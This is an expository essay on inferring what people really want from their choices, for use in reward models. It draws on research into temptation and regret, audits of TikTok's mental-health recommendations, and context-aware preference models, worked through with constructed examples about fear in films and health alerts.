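| Wishes they hadn't looked | −1 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 67% |

A helpful assistant would show such pictures to the person who is glad and keep them away from the one who is sorry, but more choices of the same kind would not help it tell the two people apart. The real figure is also an average over 73 students, who may have included all three types of people.

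The pleasantness-based assistant had a similar problem, because its data fitted both a person who likes fear and one who dislikes it but tends to pick the worse film. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

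Even complete information about what a person would do in every possible situation would not let a learner rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner. Unlike the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified, this ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner observes.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Someone who watches crash videos every night might want exactly what they do, want the exact opposite and always fail to get it, or want nothing and behave this way regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that each of these explanations is about as simple as any can be, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A friend might say that the person enjoys thrillers but can't resist crash videos when tired. That explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify when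 the temptation arises and how strong it is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives only informal arguments that sensible explanations of a person's behavior are more complex than absurd ones, and calls the claim a conjecture. But it also shows that any explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Simplicity therefore gives a learner no reason to decide that the person likes crash videos rather than hates them.

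Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But these judgments vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

### Building temptation into the model

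One such assumption is that people give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built it into a learner through hyperbolic discounting, in which people multiply the value of a result by 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

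In a constructed example, a crash video is worth +2 to a viewer at once and −3 an hour later, when they can't sleep. Its total value is −1. Let k = 1 and measure time in hours. When the video is on the screen, the viewer values it at

2 − 3/2 = +0.5

and presses play. Ten hours earlier, the same viewer would have valued it at

2/11 − 3/12 ≈ −0.07

and chosen not to see it. A learner that expected people always to discount the future at a constant rate could explain the reversal only as noise or a change of mind. One that allows for hyperbolic discounting can treat it as evidence that the viewer is giving in to temptation.

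Evans and colleagues used an example in which a person walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. One walker takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Both routes suggest that the walker wanted to eat at the café, although only the second walker got there.

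When a person chose donuts on two out of three trips, the learner gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips to the café and asked them to explain similar walks. They most favoured the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or was avoiding it.

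A probability of 59% is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it depends on which explanations the researchers allowed and the prior probability they gave each one. The human judgments show that the model's assumption resembles those people make about each other, but not that it is correct. The learner also needs to see more than the final choice. For crash videos, the equivalent of a longer route might be deleting an app before bed, which would not appear in a list of videos watched.

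### Longer sessions that are worth less

Platforms usually have detailed records of what people watch but very little information about what they think of it later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

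Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and takes system 2's preferences to be what the user really wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. After each item, system 2 still wants to continue with probability q. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v̄ on average, and the user's time would be worth W per item elsewhere. Then

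expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the term with q covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, and the term with p covers the items the user consumes after that. System 2 gets no value from those extra items and loses W on each. If the expected value of a visit is negative, system 2 keeps the user from visiting.

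The following numbers are constructed, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who sees sessions grow from 5 items to 9 can't tell from this whether the value to the user has risen to 9 or fallen to 1. If the feed keeps getting more moreish, sessions grow until the user suddenly quits, or goes "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues call it. This can happen even when profits don't conflict with users' interests, since the platform in their model is trying to make users happy.

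Making a feed somewhat more moreish can improve it if the content that appeals to system 1 is also worth more to system 2. Suspense in a good horror film probably works like this, because it makes the film hard to turn off and is part of what fans want from it. The model assumes that items are independent, so it suits a feed of short videos better than a film that builds to an ending.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compared simulated recommenders that pick what people will watch with ones that pick what they will value. Each video had five features related to the user's preferences and five related to tricks that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. A recommender that knew everything about the user succeeded about 77% of the time when it picked the video they were most likely to finish, and about 46% of the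 time when it picked the video they would value most.

The recommender with the higher completion rate gave users an average reward of about −2.4, compared with about +3 for the other, where zero meant that watching was no better or worse than doing something else. These figures depend on formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, including the assumption that tricks have no value to the user, so they are not estimates of the harm real recommenders do.

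### Feeds that respond to lingering

Most of the evidence on real feeds comes from TikTok, whose For You page picks short videos for each user. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* created more than a hundred automated accounts, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The journalists assigned each account interests but never entered them in the app. Instead, the accounts lingered on matching videos and sometimes rewatched them.

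9to5Mac describes a bot account whose assigned interests were sadness and depression. Its 15th video was a sad one lasting 35 seconds, which it watched twice. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation* (Price, 2021) reports the newspaper's conclusion that TikTok needed only the time people linger over a video to work out what they want. TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users. For example, a bot that follows a rule never gets tired of sad videos. But the feeds of accounts with varied interests also narrowed quickly.

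Amnesty International ran similar tests with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. In its 2023 research, more than half of the feed was about mental health struggles within 20 minutes, according to its *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People’s Mental Health* (2025). Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a follow-up in France, in which a researcher using three accounts watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Within 20 minutes, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. In less than three hours of use, all three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

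The researchers then replayed parts of one account's viewing history on automated accounts. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on the recommendations. Amnesty International acknowledges that 12 automated accounts is a small sample. When it asked TikTok in March 2025 what had changed since the 2023 research, the company listed well-being measures, most of which Amnesty says were already in place. TikTok did not comment on the new findings before publication.

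Accounts that only seek out sadness can't show what happens to people who try to avoid it. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested both behaviors with 30 new accounts in the first week of January 2026 and recorded 8,727 videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help with phrases such as "depression help". After that, their behavior differed only in how long they watched videos.

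| Behaviour | Share of the daily feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for 25 extra seconds and skipped others | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6–8 seconds | About 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos after about 7 seconds and watched others for longer | About 11–13% |

The searches had little effect on the number of mental health videos but changed their content. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress. Every group received some potentially harmful videos. Jamie and colleagues used a language model to label the videos, and it was only moderately accurate at recognizing harmful ones. They report no response from TikTok.

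For a *Washington Post* analysis described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), nearly 900 American users shared viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos. For each video, the journalists compared how many of the previous 50 and the next 50 were on the same topic. On average, users had to skip 2.2 mental health videos to undo the effect of watching one, but only 1.3 videos about cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said the results did not reflect how its system works. The analysis is also observational, so people who finished a mental health video may have searched for the topic as well, which could explain some of the increase in videos about it.

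These numbers may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. But investigators using different methods between 2021 and 2026 all found that watching more videos about sadness or mental health leads to more of them being recommended. That finding is better supported than any particular percentage.

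An automated account cannot regret anything, so the tests can't show whether real users would have welcomed the extra videos. They suggest that TikTok largely treats lingering on a video as a sign that the user wants more like it. Oosterwijk warns against this interpretation, because long viewing can also be a sign of anxiety. People with phobias, for example, find it hard to take their attention off pictures of what they fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a woman with obsessive compulsive disorder who had to stop using TikTok for a while because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. A system that relies on watch time could rate those videos as especially interesting to her.

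Videos about ADHD led another user to seek a diagnosis, which she says changed her life for the better, but afterwards she couldn't get the videos off her feed. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist quoted in the article, suggests that mental health may be a topic people want only sometimes. If so, some of the complaints are about a feed that doesn't adjust to context or to a change in interests, rather than about choices that people regretted from the start.

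### How to recognize regret

Later ratings can distinguish between two people who were equally upset at the time. Someone who watched *United 93* may be glad the next day that they did, while someone who spent just as long watching crash videos may not be. But people may also rate something highly because choosing it made them value it more. Oosterwijk acknowledges that this could have happened in the picture studies, where students chose between pictures before rating how interesting they were. Ratings can be low for reasons unrelated to the content, such as when someone loved a film but it kept them up until two in the morning.

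Stated wishes are useful because people can express them before temptation arises. In the constructed example, the viewer would have turned down the crash video ten hours in advance. But people sometimes say what they think they ought to want. A horror fan who is embarrassed by the habit might ask for fewer horror films and then miss them. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people often don't state what they really want, but that their choices are unreliable too. So when a person's words and choices conflict, a learner can't assume that the words are right. A stated wish can also be too broad. Someone who asks for no more videos about depression may lose the supportive ones too.

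Opt-outs are stronger evidence of a preference, because the person has acted to avoid the content. TikTok, for example, has a "not interested" button and lets users block keywords or reset their feeds. An opt-out can still mislead if the system applies it too widely, such as by recommending less horror to a fan who only dismissed a dull sequel.

It is even riskier to assume that people approve of content because they haven't opted out of it. In an Amnesty International-commissioned poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. TikTok has a menu for adjusting how often 12 topics appear, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that mental health is not among them. The woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder said the "not interested" button no longer seemed to work for her.

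Not pressing "not interested" can be only weak evidence that a viewer doesn't regret watching crash videos. In a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a viewer regrets watching them. Viewers who regret it press the button 20% of the time, and those who don't press it 2% of the time. If the viewer presses the button, the probability of regret rises to 91%. If they don't, it falls only to 45%.

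Now suppose that viewers discover the button does nothing, and those with regrets press it only 4% of the time. Learning that a viewer didn't press it now lowers the probability that they have regrets by only half a percentage point, to 49.5%. A developer who sees the button's use drop might conclude that the feed has improved, when viewers have simply given up on the button.

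## Giving the reward model the context

Some people regret watching crash videos in any setting, and no description of the situation would make the videos welcome to them. Context is more useful for the example viewer, because a learner with access to c, which marks fiction that the viewer chose and can stop, can explain the choices of both horror films and calm alerts with one rule. A developer can describe the context to the reward model in words, build its effect into the features, or have the model infer it from examples of the viewer's choices.

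### Infer the context, then score the replies

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) model preferences in two steps. The system first infers the context of a request, then scores each reply within that context. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Many judgments about replies are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the example viewer prefers the frightening option only among chosen films. In studies Pitis and colleagues cite, two people comparing the same replies agree only about 65% of the time.

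Some of this disagreement comes from judges who imagine different contexts. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) wrote the context out as follow-up questions with answers. For the request "Is coffee good for you?", a judge might also learn that the person has high blood pressure. Adding this context raised agreement between language models acting as judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, and between people by about 3 to 5. It sometimes changed which of two chatbots ranked higher. A film record could include similar context, such as whether the viewer picked the title and whether anyone else was in the room.

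Pitis and colleagues also worked out how much a mistake about the context can cost. Let z stand for a possible context, such as fiction. Given the request, its true probability is p(z) and the system's estimate is p̂(z). In that context, the true difference in value between two replies is Δ(z), and the system's estimate is Δ̂(z). The overall difference is the average of Δ(z) over the contexts, and the system's error in estimating it obeys

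error ≤ Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures scoring errors within each context, weighted by how likely the context is. The second measures errors in guessing the context, weighted by how much the choice of reply matters in that context.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to describe what happens to a man who ignores a lump under his arm. The person may want a scary story or may be a worried patient. The probability that they want a story is 0.2, but the assistant infers 0.6. A frightening reply is worth +1 if they want a story and −2 if they are a patient. A calm reply is worth 0 in either case, and the assistant knows these values exactly.

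True difference: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4

Estimated difference: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

Since the scoring is perfect, the first sum is zero. The second is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the whole error comes from the context.

The error is as large as the bound allows because the value of fear changes sign. When the system overestimates the chance of fiction, it counts a benefit that probably isn't there and leaves out part of the harm, and both mistakes favour the frightening reply. If that reply were worth +1 in fiction and +2 elsewhere, the two mistakes would partly cancel and the error would be 0.4. Wrong guesses about context therefore cause especially large errors when a preference reverses between contexts.

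In this example the assistant still chooses the calm reply, because the frightening reply's expected score of −0.2 is below zero. It would switch if it thought fiction more than two-thirds likely, or if it considered only the more likely context. In the second case it would treat the request as fiction and score the frightening reply at +1. If the user were a real patient, the true score would be −2, so the assistant would overestimate it by 3. An assistant that is unsure about the context therefore does better to include both possibilities in the calculation.

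Once the contexts are separated, a developer can also average the values across them, which avoids the Borda count that pooled training produces. But the bound doesn't make the context easy to infer. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could be a statement of which reply is better, in which case scoring would be trivial and inferring the context would be as hard as the original problem.

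### Datasets in which the preference reverses

The two-step design needs models that score replies correctly once they have the context. Pitis and colleagues found that the one earlier dataset of this kind was a poor test of this ability, because the better reply was usually obvious without any context. So they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples, called Reasonable Preference Reversal. Each pair of replies comes with one context that favours the first and another that favours the second, so a model that ignores the context does no better than chance.

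One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the draft about vitamins and history, while a student preparing for a business competition needs the one about sales. Some examples give the context as a scenario like these, and others as a one-sentence criterion for what the reply should contain. In a check of 100 examples of each kind, people agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

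| Model | Accuracy without context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Scenarios were harder because the model had to work out what they implied. Film choices are more like scenarios, since "alone at home on a Friday night" doesn't state whether the viewer wants to be scared.

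The scores in the last row are high partly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test examples. But the training also raised accuracy on another team's dataset from 67.9% to 78.7%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

In another test, Pitis and colleagues told the models that the user wanted bad examples and that poor replies should get higher ratings. One reward model, UltraRM, still favoured the reply that people had originally preferred in 71.9% of comparisons from a public chatbot site, only slightly less than the 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's figure fell to 39.3%. A reward model can evidently receive the context and still score the replies almost as if it weren't there.

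These models are now old, and the examples were synthetic, mostly in English and only one turn long. Newer tests show that recent models still have this difficulty. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests eight models from 2026 on 1,227 pairs of cases about films, food, social life and other areas. Both cases in a pair have the same remembered preference and the same request. Only the situation differs, so that the preference suits one case and not the other. The models either picked one of four replies or wrote their own.

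| Model | Picked a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable reply in both | Applied the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply recommending the urn when choosing from a list. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

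A language model graded the written replies. Lu and colleagues excluded replies that offered one option for each possibility, so the last two columns cover only replies that committed to one option. The gap is still too wide to dismiss. Filtering out irrelevant memories would not close it, because a relevance check judged the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of the pairs. A stricter instruction about when to use memories raised GPT-6 Astra's success with written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%.

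Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchPreS* that the models that followed stored preferences most faithfully also applied them most often where they didn't belong. Training an assistant to respect "this person likes to be scared" may therefore make its health alerts worse. These studies tested assistants, not reward models, and most reward model benchmarks still assume that everybody prefers the same reply (*RMGAP*, 2026). But a reward model used to train such an assistant would have to tell when that preference applies and when it doesn't.

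### A stable preference that matters more or less

Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they tried to use one person's demonstrations across many tasks. Early versions of multi-task inverse reinforcement learning sorted the demonstrations into groups and learned a separate reward for each, so nothing learned about one group helped with another. Later methods learned features shared by many tasks, or a reward that could adapt to a new task after a few examples. A developer could treat film evenings and health alerts as two such tasks, but would then need enough choices from each, or from many similar tasks.

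Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that these methods overlook a simpler effect, that context can change how much a feature matters without changing what a person wants. A kitchen robot can pass right over a stove that is off, but it should keep well away from a hot one. The owner wants safety just as much in both cases, and only the importance of distance to the stove changes.

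They build this into the reward with calibrated features. An ordinary feature φᵢ, such as the distance to the stove, runs from 0 to 1. A small neural network turns it into a calibrated feature φ′ᵢ, which also runs from 0 to 1 but depends on everything else in the situation, s:

R = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁, s) + θ₂φ′₂(φ₂, s) + … + θₖφ′ₖ(φₖ, s)

With the stove off, φ′ for stove distance should be 1 wherever the robot is. With the stove on high, it should be near 1 only when the robot is far away. The weights θ, which describe what the person cares about, stay the same in every context.

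In a contextual feature query, a person sees two situations and says which one better respects a single feature, or that they are equal. For example, a full cup held over a laptop is worse for the laptop than an empty cup in the same place, whatever the person thinks of the robot's route as a whole. The answers train the calibrated feature, φ′, through the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot then learns the weights from the person's answers to ordinary questions about which situation they prefer.

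Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. Their method reached the same accuracy as multi-task methods with a tenth of the preference queries, and was up to 15% more accurate when it had only five or ten queries. These query counts exclude the preliminary questions, although every method got the same number of those, 100 or 300 depending on the experiment. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features, because the method had to divide its preliminary questions among them. The simulated people's rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, so the structure that the method relies on was built into the test.

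Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it was, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on how hot it was. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature. They rated the uncalibrated feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, without being told which was which. They rated every trained version above the uncalibrated one, and the version trained on 50 answers above the one trained on 25, but the ratings levelled off after 50.

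Participants disagreed about how context should affect a robot's behavior. On the robot's distance to a person, six of the twelve had roughly the same preference, and the other six had five variants of that preference. If people differ this much over a robot holding a knife, a developer should hesitate to assume that context changes one horror fan's preferences in the same way as another's.

### Whether fear fits this design

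The value of fear seems to change sign with context, which a single calibrated feature cannot reproduce. If fear has a weight of −2 and a calibrated value between 0 and 1, it contributes between −2 and 0 to the reward. Context can then remove the penalty for fear but cannot make its contribution positive, even though the viewer gains 1 from fear in a chosen film.

Two features are enough, however. Suppose the viewer's dislike of fear fades to nothing in chosen fiction, while a separate feature, excitement, appears there and has a weight of 1. The constructed reward is

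R = −2f(1 − c) + fc

Multiplied out, this is −2f + 3fc, the viewer's true reward. Neither the dislike of fear nor the taste for excitement ever changes sign.

The total would be the same if the dislike stayed at full strength in the cinema and the excitement were worth 3. The two accounts give the same values to horror films and health alerts, but different values to a chosen film that frightens without exciting, such as a quiet drama about a fatal illness. If the dislike fades, that film is worth 0, and the viewer picks it over a cheerful film of value 0 half the time. The film is worth −2 if the dislike remains, and the viewer then picks it 12% of the time.

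In Andrade and Cohen's experiments, avoiders who had reminders that the ghost was an actor reported far more happiness but only a little less fear. This is some evidence that the reminders worked more by adding pleasure than by reducing fear. But the ratings measured only how strong the fear was, while a calibrated feature describes how much fear matters to a person, which can decrease even if the fear stays strong.

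Contextual feature queries could address this more directly. An assistant might ask a viewer which would bother them more, being frightened by a ghost scene or by a message about a blood test, or whether neither would. This may be harder to answer than a question about cups and laptops, because viewers would have to set aside how much they enjoy the scene.

In the robot experiments, when the context varied continuously, the trained features often did not reflect that a feature had stopped mattering, for example that stove distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. This is the most important case for fear, because the dislike of fear has to drop to zero inside the protective frame. The failure did not occur in the study with people, which used a few distinct levels of heat and sharpness, so a yes-or-no context such as chosen fiction may be safer. The method also needs features that people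 can understand and a machine can measure, and fear is easier to estimate from a film's title than whether the viewer finds it exciting.

When the design works, later changes need little new data. If the viewer grows tired of horror, a few new film choices can lower the weight on excitement without affecting how the assistant words a health alert.

### Learning the context from examples

A developer who doesn't want to name the context or the features can also give the reward model some of a person's earlier choices along with the new options, and have it infer what that person wants. Pitis and colleagues tried an early version of this with five invented users. Their trained model predicted 52.8% of the choices without information about the user, 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from two earlier choices, and 76.2% with a profile written from 32. This was close to the 80.3% it predicted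 with the user's actual profile.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to do this without writing a profile. Its parameters stay fixed, and only the examples in its input change from one person to the next. For each reply it produces two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. To compare replies A and B, it puts the two utilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a probability μ, and combines the confidences into a measure of how much evidence it has:

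τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. Together μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1 with which the person might prefer A. Its average is μ, and it becomes narrower as τ grows. With μ = 0.73, a τ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, while a τ of 99 gives 0.04. The first model has a hunch that the viewer likes horror, and the second is nearly sure how often the viewer will pick it.

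During training, a penalty pulls the curve towards complete uncertainty, and the pull weakens as the number of examples, N, increases. Hong and colleagues proved that the best μ for a single training comparison, if the model could set it freely, is

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, which they used for their main tests, this is 92% for one example and 99% for 16. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would keep pushing towards 100% even after one example.

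The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so their main benefit was flexibility. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest replies, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. An ordinary reward model can't change its preferences to match examples it is shown, but developers may not always want a model that can.

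Other models respond to examples much less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models with a person's past comparisons in the input, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons. The swapped record describes somebody with the opposite taste, yet only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models did use the examples, which raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one dataset. But they seem to have relied on clues other than the labels, such as which questions the person had asked, and they were right on only 53% of new comparisons.

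Wang, Zhao and colleagues got better results by turning each example into a temporary change to some of the model's weights, W:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the score, and η is the step size. The update raises the scores of replies that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the update, and this time 77.81% of the predictions changed.

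| Test set | One model for everyone | Examples in the input | Temporary weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

These results come from simulated users and a model with half a billion parameters. Hong and colleagues used models six to eight times that size, a different training objective and a different measure, so the two studies don't contradict each other. These results show that a model can accept a viewer's history as input and learn little about the viewer's taste from it. A developer can easily check for this by swapping the labels.

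Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, identified a further problem with people unlike those in the training data. They analysed a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, and proved that its predictions for some people stay wrong even with unlimited examples. The model averages the examples and estimates the person's weights from that average using a fixed linear conversion, but the true relationship is a curve.

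A constructed example with one feature shows the effect. Each choice counts as +1 if the viewer picks the frightening option and −1 otherwise. A viewer whose weight on fear is 1 picks it 73% of the time and averages 0.46, while a viewer whose weight is 4 picks it 98% of the time and averages 0.96. A conversion that scales 0.46 to the correct weight of 1 also scales 0.96 to about 2.1, so the model predicts that the second viewer will pick the frightening option 89% of the time instead of 98%. With several features, such distortions can also change which option ranks first.

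In simulations, the simplified model was right 93.6% of the time for familiar kinds of people and 78.3% for unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fell from 92.5% to 69.4%. With real food choices from 42 participants, the drop was smaller, from 67.5% to 63.1% after 16 examples. Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone carry too little information, and propose adding response times. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies to a particular way of reading the examples, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can recover the weights from enough varied choices.

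The example viewer's history is also difficult because it contains two opposite preferences, one for films and one for alerts. Hong and colleagues tested mixed examples by reversing between 0% and 100% of the labels. With 64 examples, the share of predictions that followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed labels by only 7.6 percentage points on average. Matching the mixture this closely is good when it represents a real compromise. For the viewer, though, the model would be wrong to infer a moderate taste for fear everywhere, as the learner with the pooled record did. It has to use the film examples to predict choices about films and the alert examples to predict choices about alerts.

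*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make such connections. In one of its 756 simulated histories, a researcher wants to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The models saw eight earlier conversations and a new request, and had to infer which preference applied. None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, so at least half of what they inferred was wrong and they missed at least a third of what the user wanted. They sometimes failed to recognize which earlier conversations were relevant.

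### Two weights and only film choices

A reward model can't learn the effect of context from choices all made in the same context, even if it can represent that effect perfectly. The earlier learner, which fitted R = af + bfc, could learn only that a + b = 1 from the film choices. Because it favoured small weights, it set both a and b to 0.5. The usual penalty on large weights, a² + b², is 0.5 for these weights but 13 for the true ones, a = −2 and b = 3. The model therefore still scores the alarming alert higher.

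The even split comes from how the developer happened to write the formula. Other ways of writing it describe the same possible viewers and fit the film choices equally well, but the penalty then leads to different weights.

| Features in the formula | True weights | Weights learned from films | Predicted preference for the alarming alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear; fear in chosen fiction | −2 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% |
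| Fear; fear outside chosen fiction | 1 and −3 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| Fear in chosen fiction; fear outside it | 1 and −2 | 1 and 0 | 50% |

The last row matches the design with separate features for excitement and dislike. This design is the most cautious of the three because the assistant has no preference about alerts until it gets evidence. But the assistant would still be equally likely to choose the alarming or the calm wording.

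Temporary weight updates have the same limit. Suppose the model's internal summary of each option contains only f and fc. The horror film differs from the quiet film by (1, 1), and the alarming alert differs from the calm one by (1, 0), so an update based on a film choice raises the alarming alert's lead by half as much as the horror film's. A large model has a much richer summary. If it represents frightening stories and frightening medical news very differently, less of the update will carry over, but the film choices themselves don't create that difference.

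Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied this kind of overlap by controlling how often users' aims matched the type of request they wrote, from always to half the time. They tested reward models on requests that matched the aim and on requests that didn't. A record of only film choices corresponds to the case where aim and request type always match.

A developer can fill the gap in the record with an assumption. If the penalty measures the distance from a starting guess of a = −2 and b = 0, meaning that people dislike fear everywhere, fitting the film choices raises both weights by 1.5, to −0.5 and 1.5. The model then predicts that the viewer will choose the alarming alert 38% of the time, so the assistant sends the calm one. The predicted preference is in the right direction but has only a quarter of its true strength, because the film choices weakened a correct assumption about alerts. Choices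 between two alerts would correct this directly, since c = 0 removes b from the comparison and the choices then depend only on a.

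## How finely to divide contexts

An assistant can learn a user's preferences about alerts from choices between two alerts, but the developer must first decide to treat alerts as a separate context. With too few contexts, the assistant applies film choices to blood tests. But dividing contexts too finely leaves it without relevant evidence, because if every evening is a separate context, last night's choice doesn't help predict tonight's.

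Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what counts as an outcome, meaning one of the things a person can prefer to another. Fear in a cinema and fear in a dark street might be one outcome that people value differently in the two places, or two separate outcomes. The example viewer's reward fits both descriptions. In R = −2f + 3fc, fear is a single feature whose value depends on c. A list with one entry for cinema fear, worth +1, and another for street fear, worth −2, gives the same totals. The two differ in an unfamiliar case such as a haunted house, where the formula gives a value once the learner knows whether c is 1, but the list needs a third entry.

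### Choices that depend on the menu

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss his example of a guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium one when there is also a large one. Her choices break a standard rule of consistency, which says that someone who picks the medium slice out of three should still pick it after the large one has gone.

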